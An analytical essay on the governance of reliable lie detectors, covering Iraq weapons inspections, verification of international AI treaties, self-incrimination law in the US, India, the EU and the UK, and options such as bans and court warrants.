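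In April 2021, sheriff's deputies in Elizabeth City, North Carolina, shot and killed Andrew Brown Jr. in his car. His family at first saw only 20 seconds of video. A judge later let them watch about 19 minutes out of nearly two hours, but refused to release the recordings to the press. The family's lawyers said Brown had been driving away from the deputies, while the district attorney said Brown had driven at them. In May the district attorney announced that he would not charge anyone and played parts of the recordings at his press conference, so a public official decided which parts the public saw.

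Citizens who make their own recordings of the police don't face this problem. In 2013 American courts and the Obama administration said that the right to record police in public places was settled law. *DAVID BRIN's transparency page* called this the most important civil liberties victory of the century so far.

The police could make similar choices with recordings of lie detector tests. If they asked an honest suspect 200 questions over several days, there would be about an 18% chance that a reliable machine flagged at least one answer. They could then show a jury only that answer. A suspect who left every session with a full copy of the recording could play the jury the other 199.

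## Governments that test each other's officials under treaties

Governments, like suspects, can find it hard to prove that they are honest. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq told inspectors that it had done only laboratory research on VX, a nerve agent. By 1995 the inspectors had evidence of a much larger programme, and in 1996 Iraq admitted making 3.9 tonnes of VX, according to *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work*, an appendix to a UN report. Iraq said it had destroyed all of the VX in 1991, but no inspector saw it do so.

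Iraq's claim that it had no stockpile left was probably true. American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found some old chemical shells but no stockpile, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991. But it had also destroyed many of the records that could have supported its claim, and after five years of lies nobody would take its word. UNMOVIC, the UN commission that searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and missiles in 2002 and 2003, wrote in *Observations and Lessons Learned* that proving a negative is often a "mission impossible" for a country in this position.

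More searching could not settle whether Iraq had banned weapons, because finding nothing at some sites does not rule out weapons at others. Cortright, Millar and colleagues (2003), in *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq*, counted more than 350 inspections in the first two months, with full access to Iraqi facilities. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. In June, Arms Control Today's *Verifying Arms Control Agreements* noted that an expanded American search had not found any banned weapons either.

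A reliable lie detector would have given Iraq a way to support its denial. Suppose the inspectors had asked 20 people who ran the VX programme whether they knew of any VX that Iraq still had. If all 20 knew of a hidden stock, the machine would almost certainly have flagged at least 19. If none did, the chance of it flagging anyone would have been 2%. Governments could also have used it to test informants. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons factories, and the US secretary of state described them to the Security Council in February 2003. In 2011 the defector admitted that he had made them up.

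Officials can be wrong about their own country's weapons. In December 2002 Saddam Hussein told his senior generals that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and some of them were surprised. If inspectors had tested those generals a month earlier, the generals might have sincerely said that Iraq was hiding weapons. A government can also have a reason to refuse a test that it would pass. Saddam may not have wanted to prove publicly that Iraq had no such weapons. He later told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react.

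### Minders and private interviews

Some treaties already let inspectors question people. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors can interview a facility's staff while representatives of the inspected state listen. The representatives can object to questions they consider irrelevant, and the inspectors can report any refusal to answer. Members can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. No member has ever used this right, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). A right to test foreign officials might also go unused, because any government that used it would expect a similar demand in return.

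In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations about nuclear inspections, one speaker calls access to individuals one of the main lessons of Iraq. During the 1990s, Iraqi escorts, or "minders", delayed inspectors, and the people inspectors interviewed often contradicted themselves. The UN Security Council therefore gave inspectors much stronger rights in *Resolution 1441* (November 2002). Iraq had to name everyone who had ever worked on its weapons programmes. Inspectors could interview anyone in private, wherever they chose, and could take people and their families abroad for the interview.

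These rights had little effect at first. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that his inspectors had asked 11 people in Baghdad for interviews. All of them insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at the Iraqi office that dealt with the inspectors. Blix suggested that they might want evidence that they had said nothing the authorities disliked. By 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion, UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for private interviews, and 10 had accepted on its terms.

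If Blix was right, the minder threatened the scientist but could also vouch for him. A scientist who met inspectors alone could not prove afterwards that he had kept quiet, so a private interview was dangerous even if he had no secrets. Iraqis also knew what had happened to Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes. He fled to Jordan in 1995 and told UN inspectors, among other things, that he had ordered the destruction of all Iraq's chemical weapons. He went home the following year, and gunmen killed him within days.

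Kamel's denial did not reassure the inspectors. After he defected, Iraq admitted to more of its past work, and UNMOVIC records that inspectors became more sceptical of what Iraq told them. A lie detector would have helped them separate Kamel's true statements from any false ones.

It would also have made minders less of an obstacle, because a scientist could no longer protect a secret by repeating the official denial. But it would have put the scientist in more danger, because if he lied as instructed and failed the test, he would have given the secret away in front of the people who could punish him.

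### Whether to develop lie detectors for an AI treaty

Researchers who design treaties to limit AI face a harder version of the problem that arose in Iraq, because a computer program is easier to hide than a chemical plant. Two of their proposals treat lie detection very differently.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance with rules for AI projects that use thousands of specialized chips for months. Three depend on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Interviews are cheap and could start quickly, but they fail if the people hiding a violation can lie convincingly. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that better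 lie detection could make interviews fairly robust, but they do not recommend developing it and leave it off their list of research priorities because they consider it "highly abusable tech".

This position makes sense within their plan, because they intend each of the six methods to provide evidence of compliance without the others. A treaty could therefore manage with weaker interviews. A power meter in a data centre, unlike a lie detector, is also of little use to a ruler looking for disloyal generals. But they accept that governments could probably evade the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. Countries that signed a treaty soon would have to depend heavily on interviews, which is when a lie detector would help most.

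Scher considers a treaty that also bans research into better methods of building AI. Such research can be very hard to detect. Around half of the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight high-end chips provide, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small. But only thousands or tens of thousands of people are likely to matter to such research, so tracking them may be easier than tracking the chips.

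Scher therefore includes lie detection among 28 possible ways to verify a ban. Governments would sponsor research into it, then use it when talking to these researchers and to officials who would probably know about a secret project. Better lie detection would make interviews, meetings and public statements more credible. Scher accepts that the polygraph is unproven for screening, but argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation.

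That last argument depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose inspectors ask 50 officials whether they know of a violation, and those who do know deny it. The table shows how many officials each machine would flag on average:

| Machine | Nobody knows of a violation | Three officials know | All 50 know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 75% of the time | 12.5 | 14 | 37.5 |
| Right 99.9% of the time | 0.05 | 3 | 50 |

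The weaker machine would easily reveal a secret that all 50 officials knew, provided its errors were independent. It would be almost useless if only three knew, because 14 flags could easily occur by chance even if nobody were lying. Its errors might not be independent, since the officials of a country under suspicion may all be nervous enough to look like liars.

The two proposals are closer than they first appear. Scher catalogues options, some of which may prove undesirable, and ranks lie detection seventh of eight ways to deal with secret projects, behind whistleblowers and ordinary interviews. Scher also warns that governments could misuse verification for political repression. The proposals differ partly because they are meant to detect different things. Hardware can monitor thousands of chips in a known data centre but not a few people with eight chips in an unknown one, so Scher has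 fewer substitutes for questioning people.

They may also differ about which risks are worth taking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), an earlier draft treaty, calls even a 10% chance of human extinction from AI unacceptable. It concedes that the treaty would create some openings for authoritarian rule, though fewer than the present course. Someone who accepts that comparison has a strong reason to consider lie detectors, but there is much less reason to risk helping dictators for anyone who thinks that extinction is unlikely or that hardware could prevent it. Neither proposal estimates how many more violations lie detectors would catch or how much they would help dictators, so the disagreement is mostly a matter of judgement.

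### A test that two rivals could accept

The proposals also differ on who should be in the room during an ordinary interview. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, want interviews held in neutral locations with guarantees of safety, and think this could be ready within a year. Under the 2025 draft treaty, American and Chinese interviewers would question researchers, and a researcher's home state may have an observer watch to prevent misconduct. The observer could intimidate the researcher, as an Iraqi minder did, but without one, foreign agents could threaten the researcher or try to recruit him. Baker and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews.

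Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every AI training run above a certain size. They could use lie detectors to check each other's declarations. Once a year, each country would choose 100 of the other's officials and researchers, who would travel to a centre in a neutral country. A citizen of a third country would ask them three questions that both governments had agreed in advance, such as "Do you know of any undeclared training run above the limit since last January?" An observer from each side would make sure nobody asked anything else.

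Two lie detectors analyse the same recording. Each country builds one and lets the other inspect it, since neither would trust a machine that only its rival had checked. For each country, the centre then tells both governments only whether both machines passed every answer. If the result is "no", the only consequence is that the other country may make one physical inspection.

This rule limits what a rigged machine can achieve. China could build a machine that passed every Chinese official, but the American machine would still flag those who lied. The United States could build one that flagged honest Chinese officials, but it would gain only an inspection, which many treaties allow anyway. If both machines are reliable and their errors are independent, a country that keeps the treaty has about a 45% chance each year of getting a "no" by mistake. It would therefore host an unnecessary inspection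 roughly every other year, which is inconvenient but much better than an unfounded accusation.

Reporting a single result also protects the examinees. Each one says "no" aloud in front of an observer from their own country, and nobody learns whose answer caused the inspection. A scientist who wanted to expose a secret project could deny that it existed and let the machines flag the lie.

The centre would have to destroy the recordings once it had the result. Otherwise each government would have recordings of its rival's most important officials, and might later use a better program to search them for doubts or weaknesses. A police suspect needs a copy to challenge a false result, but a government can challenge one through the physical inspection.

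The treaty would also have to deal with officials who refuse to be tested. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear agreements can treat a state's failure to cooperate as a sign of a violation. An AI treaty could likewise treat an official's refusal as evidence against the state, but forbid the state from punishing the official.

### How a government could get round the test

The easiest way to beat this procedure is to keep officials ignorant. A minister who has never heard of a secret project will pass every time. Random selection helps only if enough people know the secret. Suppose the examinees come from a list of 5,000 people, which is roughly how many technical staff the 2025 draft treaty estimates work at the top AI companies. The largest project in this table has as many people as OpenAI listed as contributors to its GPT-4 model:

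| People on the list who know of the project | Chance of testing at least one in a year | Chance of testing at least one in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 287 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 33% | 87% |
| 3 | 6% | 26% |

A government could also staff the project with people who are not on the list. Inspectors could then ask the official who compiled the list whether she had left anyone out. They could also ask each minister whether she had told anyone to keep AI projects from her, which would expose deliberate ignorance. But a minister would still pass if her staff had decided to tell her nothing without being asked.

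The chances in the table will fall as AI does more of the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers. A project that once needed 287 people might then need only three. Baker and colleagues reply that some people would probably remain, such as leaders and the staff who build and maintain data centres. Inspectors would therefore learn more by testing the few people who could order a secret project than by testing a random sample of engineers.

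Inspectors can also use questions to spy. Iraq accused UN inspectors in the 1990s of gathering intelligence for hostile governments, and UNMOVIC acknowledges a strong perception that the earlier commission was under American influence. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. An inspector who had a lie detector and could ask anything could find a secret site by repeatedly asking which half of the remaining map it was in, like the interrogator looking for a rebel. Under the procedure above, each government learns only one yes or no a year about the other, but this leaves it with little idea where to send its inspectors. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes this as a general problem in verifying AI agreements: getting more assurance can expose valuable secrets, and trying to protect those secrets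 leaves more doubt.

A government could also use the technology at home for loyalty tests. Using two machines makes this risk worse, because each government has to understand lie detectors well enough to build one and check its rival's. A government could also make its officials rehearse the test before they travelled, and find excuses to keep back anyone who failed.

Keller doubts that anyone could restrict such a technology to good purposes. He cites IBM, which sold policing software in China that the authorities used for repression in Xinjiang. IBM cut its ties and tried to stop the software's distribution, but could not undo what it had made. A treaty could forbid governments to use lie detectors at home, and the inspectors could add a question about this to the annual test, but a government that intended to test its own generals would probably refuse to sign.

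Keller's objection is much stronger before reliable lie detectors exist than afterwards. Developing the first ones for a treaty could give both rulers a tool that they would keep even if the treaty collapsed. But if both governments already use lie detectors at home, a few more at a treaty centre would add little danger and might prevent a war. Baker and colleagues could therefore oppose developing lie detectors now and, without contradicting themselves, support using them in treaties later if someone else had built them.

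Lie detectors would be less useful for checking what leaders intend to do. A country far ahead in AI might want to convince its rivals that it would never use its lead to destroy them. Its president could pass a test on this, but she might later change her mind or lose an election to someone who had made no such promise. Questions about intentions could also make war more likely. A president might threaten to use nuclear weapons to defend an ally without really intending to, and the threat might keep the peace as long as nobody was sure she was bluffing. If a treaty required her to answer a question about the threat during a test, her rivals would find out that she was.

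## What the law already says about compelled truth tests

A president can refuse to sign a treaty that would make her take a lie detection test, but a suspect in a police station has only the law to protect him. Judges and legislators made much of that law with unreliable machines in mind. A rule that excludes tests because they make too many mistakes, like the one the US Supreme Court upheld in United States v. Scheffer, will be hard to defend once a reliable test exists. Rules meant to stop people from reading someone's mind against his will, or to protect weak people from powerful questioners, are more likely to last.

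### Silence and brain signals in the United States

Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, nobody can be "compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the Supreme Court held that this protects testimony but not physical evidence, so police can force a suspect to give blood but not to confess. The court also suggested that forcing a suspect to take a lie detector test would go against the spirit of the amendment, because the examiner measures the suspect's body to learn what he knows. That reasoning would apply equally to a machine that never made a mistake. But the court didn't need the remark to decide the case, so later courts don't have to follow it.

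A suspect can defeat an ordinary lie detector by saying nothing. But if police put a headset on a murder suspect, show him pictures of six knives, and use his brain activity to test whether he recognizes the murder weapon, they may learn, without his saying a word, that he knows something only the killer would know.

In *Incriminating Thoughts* (2012), the law professor Nita Farahany proposed replacing the court's two categories with four. "Identifying" evidence includes fingerprints, and "automatic" evidence includes a racing heart. "Memorialized" evidence is already recorded, in a diary or in memory. "Uttered" evidence is a response, given aloud or silently. On her reading of the cases, the Fifth Amendment protects only utterances. If police asked the suspect whether he was the killer and the headset picked up a silent "yes", they would have compelled an utterance. His recognition of the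 knife would more likely count as automatic or memorialized, and police can already seize a diary. Farahany was uncomfortable with this result, and she has since argued for a new right to "cognitive liberty".

Another law professor, Dov Fox, started from the purpose of the right to silence in *The Right to Silence as Protecting Mental Control* (2009). A later article, *The Right to Silence Protects Mental Control* (2010), describes two common explanations for the right. One is that it keeps innocent suspects from damaging their own cases. The other is that it spares guilty suspects a cruel choice between confessing, lying under oath and being punished for silence. A reliable headset would weaken both, because it would clear innocent suspects and leave guilty ones with no choice to make. Yet most people feel that police should not take thoughts out of a suspect's head. Fox concludes that the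 right protects people's control over their own minds, which would rule out the knife test however accurate it was.

Fox explains that feeling better, but Farahany's account fits existing law better. American courts regularly order witnesses to reveal what they know about other people's crimes, so the law does not give people complete control over what is in their minds. A judge who followed precedent closely might therefore allow the knife test, while one who focused on the right's purpose might forbid it.

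No Supreme Court decision settles whether thoughts detected by a brain scan count as testimony, and a law professor interviewed by TalksOnLaw said that we do not really know. Courts already struggle with whether unlocking a phone with a thumbprint counts as testimony. In *United States v. Payne* (2024), one federal appeals court held that police could use a man's thumb to unlock his phone because this took no mental effort from him. In *United States v. Brown* (2025), another held that ordering a man to unlock a phone with his thumb did compel testimony because it revealed that he controlled the phone. Farahany argues in CAFE's *The Thumb, the Thought, and the Fifth* that the judges were looking for distinctions that the old categories cannot provide.

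Even if Fox won in court, the privilege would leave many people unprotected. It applies only when the answers could help convict the person giving them. Prosecutors can compel a witness to talk by promising not to use her answers against her. A government agency can make a similar promise to an employee and then dismiss him if he refuses to answer questions about his work. The minister could therefore force her clerk to say whether he gave the contract to a newspaper, provided nobody used his answer to prosecute him. The Fifth Amendment also does not restrict private employers.

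### India's ban on forced tests

India's Supreme Court has gone much further. By the 2000s, Indian police were using three techniques on suspects: the polygraph; "narcoanalysis", in which a doctor injects a drug to make the suspect talk; and a brain test, in which electrodes on the scalp record how the suspect responds to words or pictures connected with the crime. In 2008 a court in Pune sentenced a young woman to life in prison for poisoning her former fiancé, partly because a brain test seemed to show that she remembered doing it.

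In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka*, decided on 5 May 2010, three judges ruled that police could not use any of these techniques on people without their consent. Slaw's *India's Supreme Court Rules Against Involuntary Tests* (2010) reported that they found forced tests violated both the right against self-incrimination and the "substantive due process" that the state owes anyone whose liberty it restricts. The judges doubted that the techniques were reliable, but they objected mainly to the compulsion. They reasoned that a test result counts as testimony because it conveys the suspect's personal knowledge even if he stays silent, and under that reasoning a forced test would be unlawful even if it were perfectly accurate.

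People can still volunteer for a test if they have access to a lawyer and confirm their consent before a magistrate. The result is not evidence, since even volunteers cannot consciously control their responses. But the Supreme Court of India's *Smt. Selvi & Ors. v. State of Karnataka* (2010) allows courts to admit material that police later discover with the help of a voluntary test. For example, if a suspect reveals where he buried a knife, prosecutors may be able to use the knife. Police therefore have good reason to press for consent, and a suspect in custody may fear that refusing will make him look guilty.

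Police and lower courts have not always followed the ruling. In 2025 the Supreme Court overturned a decision by the High Court in Patna, which had accepted a police plan to use narcoanalysis on all the accused in a case about a missing woman. The Supreme Court also said that a suspect has no absolute right to insist on a test.

The ban may also lead police to physically abuse more suspects. In August 2010 a member of India's upper house asked the government whether police would now rely more on such abuse, known as "third degree" interrogation (Rajya Sabha, 2010). Friedman's novel describes the opposite danger, that the truth test itself encourages torture. Both dangers could be real. In *Selvi* the judges refused to accept forced tests as a gentler alternative to beatings, because that would only replace one abuse with another.

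### An absolute right with unclear limits

International law offers stronger protection through the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, which guarantees freedom of thought. Governments may restrict how people express their beliefs, for instance to protect public safety, but they can never lawfully interfere with thought itself. Alegre and Shull's *Freedom of Thought* puts this right on the same level as the bans on torture and slavery. Most other rights can be balanced against the public interest, and a more accurate test would tip that balance towards testing. Freedom of thought is absolute, so a test's accuracy could not justify interfering with it.

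It is hard to say what counts as interference. A 2021 report by the UN special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief called the right's scope "largely underdeveloped and poorly understood". The Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the treaty, had almost never ruled on it.

If every memory counted as a thought, no court could order a witness to say what she saw. One solution is to apply the absolute right to opinions and loyalties but not to memories of events. A government could then never ask "Would you like to see me replaced?", though it might be able to ask "Did you take a bribe?" This reading fits one of the committee's few relevant decisions, a 2003 finding that South Korea had violated the rights of Yong-Joo Kang. The country had kept him in solitary confinement for 13 years, apparently because of his supposed communist beliefs.

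Another solution is to protect everything in a person's mind but let courts demand spoken answers. This would forbid the knife test, but it is less clear whether it would forbid a lie detector, because the examinee chooses to speak and the machine then reveals something she did not choose to tell. A court would have to decide whether the machine was checking her testimony or extracting more testimony from her.

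A ban on loyalty tests would be consistent with either reading, regardless of how accurate the tests were. But the committee cannot enforce its decisions, and China, which signed the treaty in 1998, has never ratified it. The right would be most useful in countries where judges can already overrule the government.

### The European Union's two sets of rules

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI systems by use. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act describes such systems as scientifically weak, and as intrusive in places where one side has much more power than the other. A reliable machine would answer the first objection but make the second more serious, because workers would have more to fear from an employer who could read their feelings correctly.

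The European Commission's guidelines, however, apply the ban only to systems that use biometric data, such as facial expressions or the sound of a voice, so it does not cover a program that infers feelings from the wording of an email, as a language-based loyalty test might. Data protection law and the Act's other rules on using AI to manage workers would still apply, but they do not forbid such a test outright.

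The Act treats the police and migration authorities more leniently. It classes their "polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk, which means they are legal if other laws permit them and developers and users meet certain conditions. Developers must test the systems' accuracy and design them so that a person can oversee them. Authorities must assess how the systems could affect people's rights. The systems must also be registered, but in a part of the EU's database that the public cannot see. The Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it would not stop a president from testing his generals.

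The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. The ban on inferring emotions at work stayed in force. A shop assistant in France is therefore better protected from a machine that examines her face than an asylum seeker at the border is, although the asylum seeker has far less power over the person asking the questions. Governments can reply that border guards answer to courts and have to decide whom to believe, but that justifies only tests that asylum seekers request.

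### The border guard on the screen

The EU had already spent about €4.5 million between 2016 and 2019 on iBorderCtrl, a research project that piloted such a machine in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers answered an animated border guard's questions on webcam, while software based on Silent Talker, the British program described earlier, analysed small movements of their faces. The system then produced a risk score for a human guard.

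A reporter for The Intercept tried it in 2019 at the border between Serbia and Hungary. She answered 16 questions honestly, and the machine marked four answers as false. She found out only by requesting her own data. One traveller's result proves little about a machine's accuracy, but even small error rates add up over 16 questions. If a machine passes 75% of honest answers and its errors are independent, only about 1% of honest travellers will pass all 16. A machine that passes 99.9% of honest answers would still flag about 16,000 of every million honest travellers at least once.

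Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the agency that funded the project for its documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. The agency withheld most of them to protect the developers' commercial interests. In 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the agency could withhold material about the project's own methods, but not material that assessed such technology in general. Breyer appealed to the EU's highest court, arguing that the public interest required more openness. De Bandt's *Breyer Case* covers that court's judgment of 7 September 2023, which went against him.

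The courts were dealing with a research project, and they might demand more openness about a machine that guards used every day. But commercial secrecy kept citizens from seeing much of the evidence when they needed to debate whether anyone should build such a machine, and better accuracy would not correct that problem.

### New laws on brain data

Other lawmakers have started with the data that wearable devices collect. Headbands, watches and earphones can already pick up signals that reveal something about the wearer's state of mind, and UN News (2025) reported that manufacturers were free to sell this information. In November 2025 the members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology, which includes devices that record brain activity. It calls for respect for freedom of thought and people's control over their own minds. Farahany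 helped lead the group that drafted it, according to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*. But the recommendation is not binding, as Global Issues' *Mind over machine* (2025) explains, so its effect depends on national laws.

Some laws already protect brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete data that its headset had collected from a former senator. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025, and Connecticut's law took effect in July 2026.

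None of these laws depends on brain readings being inaccurate, so a better machine would not undermine them. But the American laws mainly restrict companies, not the police. They also rely heavily on letting people refuse or limit the use of their data, which would give little protection to an applicant whose rivals had all agreed to a test. California's rules on neural data exclude information that a company infers from other kinds of data, so an employer would have to follow them if it used a headset to find out whether a worker was lying, but not if it reached the same conclusion from her emails.

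A legislature could avoid this problem by regulating what is inferred about a person rather than the type of data used. The American ban on most workplace lie detectors already does this to some extent. A similar law could forbid employers from using machines to infer workers' honesty or loyalty, whether from brain waves, voices or old emails.

### How Britain's tests spread

England and Wales have spent more than 15 years testing people who cannot freely refuse. The tests began with sex offenders released "on licence", which means that they serve the rest of their sentence outside prison under certain conditions. Parliament allowed polygraph tests as one of these conditions in 2007, and the government tried them in two regions from 2009. The power then grew:

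| Date | Who became eligible for compulsory tests |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | High-risk sex offenders on licence throughout England and Wales |
| June 2021 | Released terrorist offenders |
| July 2021 | Released domestic abusers, in a three-year pilot |
| 2022 | People convicted of a wider range of sexual offences, including some committed abroad |
| June 2026 | Some released murderers who may commit sexual offences, and people whose older crimes were connected with terrorism |

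The latest of these extensions came in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). More are likely, since in May 2026 the government announced plans to add people convicted of working for hostile states, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026).

Kotsoglou and Oswald (2025) note in *Falling behind the PACE* that a 2021 law also allowed polygraph tests for people under terrorism prevention measures, which can restrict suspects who have not been convicted. They found through freedom of information requests that police forces were also testing people without any specific law to authorize it. Police tested some suspects to inform child protection decisions, and made tests a condition of some cautions. Thirteen forces carried out more than 700 tests in 2022, the most in five years, according to Liberty Investigates' *Rise of polygraph testing sparks concern about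 police powers*.

Each extension made the next one look minor. Thompson's *Polygraphs provide useful information in up to 70 per cent of cases* (2020) reports that the chair of the House of Commons Justice Committee warned that year of "mission creep" if testing were extended to terrorists. The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Bill Overview IA* (2025) argued for testing more terrorists because the existing rules left "a gap" that depended on when they had committed their crimes, which presented the new power as a correction to an old one. The people affected also have few defenders. Kotsoglou and Oswald suggest that the public may pay less attention because the offenders' crimes are so repellent.

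Still, the probation service, which supervises offenders on licence, carried out just over 9,000 tests between 2014 and mid-2025, far fewer than the Pentagon gave in a single year. Nearly all the people tested had committed serious crimes. Scotland does not use the polygraph in criminal justice at all. When UK ministers wanted to extend it there in 2021, the Scottish government said that the Scottish Parliament should decide on such a fundamental change, according to Parallel Parliament's *National Security Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2022), and the ministers dropped the plan. The spread of testing is therefore not inevitable, but the British record gives little reason to expect a legislature to keep a test limited to the group it was introduced for.

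The government mainly argues that the tests lead people to reveal useful information. In the first pilot, 76.5% of the offenders who faced a polygraph disclosed something relevant to their supervision, compared with 51.2% of a comparison group. The government's *Mandatory polygraph tests factsheet* describes J, a man convicted of abusing boys, who denied having any contact with children and failed the test. Police then found three boys at his home. Kotsoglou and Oswald object that the pilot's evaluators counted disclosures without establishing whether they were true. No randomized trial has shown that the tests reduce reoffending.

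Opponents have relied heavily on the polygraph's errors. In the same 2022 debate, MPs tried to remove polygraph tests from a bill on hostile states because they considered them too unreliable. A reliable machine would defeat that argument and help the government in court. A sex offender in the first pilot claimed that the test violated his right to a private life, but judges accepted that it was necessary and proportionate for preventing crime. They could accept an accurate test on those grounds more easily. Kotsoglou and Oswald's complaint about the police would still apply, because it concerns rules too vague for people to tell who may face a test, or why.

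British law limits what can follow from a test. Prosecutors cannot use an offender's answers or bodily reactions against him in a criminal trial. The probation service cannot send him back to prison merely for failing, but it can if he refuses the test, tries to cheat, or admits something that shows he is too dangerous to remain free. It can also test him more often and impose new conditions. The police can investigate what he says and charge him if they find other evidence.

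Some of these limits would be easier to remove than others. An Act of Parliament bars the use of test results in criminal trials. But HMPPS's *Polygraph Examinations* (2021), the prison and probation service's rules, describes the ban on returning people to prison for a failed test as a "policy position". If many offenders lie about breaking their conditions, nearly everyone who failed a reliable test would be lying. Ministers who wanted to send them straight back to prison could change the policy without a vote in Parliament.

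## Six ways to allocate control, compared

Any arrangement for controlling a reliable lie detector should be judged partly on how easily a later government or parliament could loosen it, as Britain's polygraph rules show. It should also be judged on what happens if the government turns against its own people, whether it preserves the benefits of lie detection, and whether anyone can enforce the rules once the software is cheap and easy to copy.

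Six arrangements cover most of what people have proposed: a ban, court warrants, licensed private operators, tests for high officials only, open access with limits on questions, and joint custody by several countries. Most advocates settle only one or two of the five points of control, so comparing the arrangements requires filling in the rest.

### A ban

A ban on use would forbid anyone to sell a lie detector or question people with one, and courts and employers would have to ignore any result that reached them. A ban on development would also forbid people to build the machines or collect data to train them. Keller asks researchers and investors to stop this work voluntarily, which would have a similar effect if enough of them agreed. Oravec asks personnel managers to give up lie detection technology wherever they have the choice, and to build trust between people instead.

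The best argument for a ban on development is that a would-be dictator would inherit no machines, trained operators or files of old results. He would have to get a machine and find out whether it worked before he could test his generals, which would give them more time to act against him. A ban on use would give the generals less time, because he could buy a machine from a country that allowed their use. Either ban would prevent unraveling, since Ana would have no certificate to show. Either would also be simple to apply, because an inspector who discovered a test wouldn't have to judge whether its questions were fair.

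This option would give up nearly all of the benefits. An innocent prisoner could not use a test to get his case reopened, and a country in Iraq's position could not use one to support a true denial.

The closest precedent is a 1988 law in which the U.S. Congress banned lie detectors in private workplaces but exempted government agencies. A general ban with the same exemption might be the worst outcome from Keller's point of view, since only governments would have working machines.

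Cheap software would weaken a ban on use but not make it pointless. If a chain of shops tested thousands of applicants, many managers would have to know, and any of them could report it. But a single manager who secretly ran a program on a recorded interview might never be caught. A later parliament could also add exceptions one at a time, starting with people whom few voters would defend, as Britain did with sex offenders.

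### Courts and warrants

A second possibility is to let only courts order tests. Police or prosecutors investigating a serious crime would apply to a judge, who would approve each question. The examinee would have to answer unless the law gave him a right to silence, and the judge could punish an unlawful refusal as she would a witness's refusal to testify. A court employee would run the machine. A failed test could support other evidence but would not be enough to convict anyone by itself.

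The main attraction is that investigators would have to give someone outside the investigation a good reason for testing a particular person. Flags would also be right more often than in mass screening, because a larger share of the people tested would be lying.

American wiretaps show how such a system might develop. *Mission Creep and Wiretap Act 'Super Warrants'* (Granick, Toomey and colleagues, 2019) describes the conditions that Congress set for wiretaps in 1968. Investigators must have good reason to expect evidence of a crime on an approved list. They must also show that other methods have failed or probably would fail, and they must avoid recording irrelevant conversations.

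Judges hardly ever refuse a wiretap. From 1968 to 2017 they approved 70,069 applications and denied 42, or about one in 1,700, according to *Title III Wiretap Orders*, a table compiled by the privacy group EPIC. Between 2005 and 2015 they denied eight of 30,694, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Authorized Intercepts Granted Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2519*.

Judges may be stricter than these figures suggest, because prosecutors who expect close questioning may improve weak applications or never file them. In 2025, for example, the court that authorizes surveillance of suspected foreign agents approved all 250 final applications that asked for electronic surveillance, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). But it had earlier received 257 proposals, including some for physical searches alone. It granted 157 of these as proposed, modified 82, and denied 15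 in part and three in full, which means it changed or rejected 39% of the government's initial proposals.

Congress has weakened the wiretap rules more visibly than judges have. In 1968, the list of crimes that police could use wiretaps to investigate had 24 categories, nearly all connected with national security or organized crime. Congress has since amended the list 31 times, and it now includes making false statements in a passport application. Appeals courts have also ruled that police don't have to save wiretaps for a last resort. Granick and colleagues conclude that some investigative methods may be too dangerous to allow under any rules.

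Still, use does not always grow. Judges authorized 301 wiretaps in 1969 and 4,148 in 2015, but only 1,735 in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. The average wiretap that year cost $92,963, which probably discourages police more than the risk that a judge will refuse. An automated lie detector test might cost almost nothing, so judges would have to provide the restraint that cost now provides for wiretaps.

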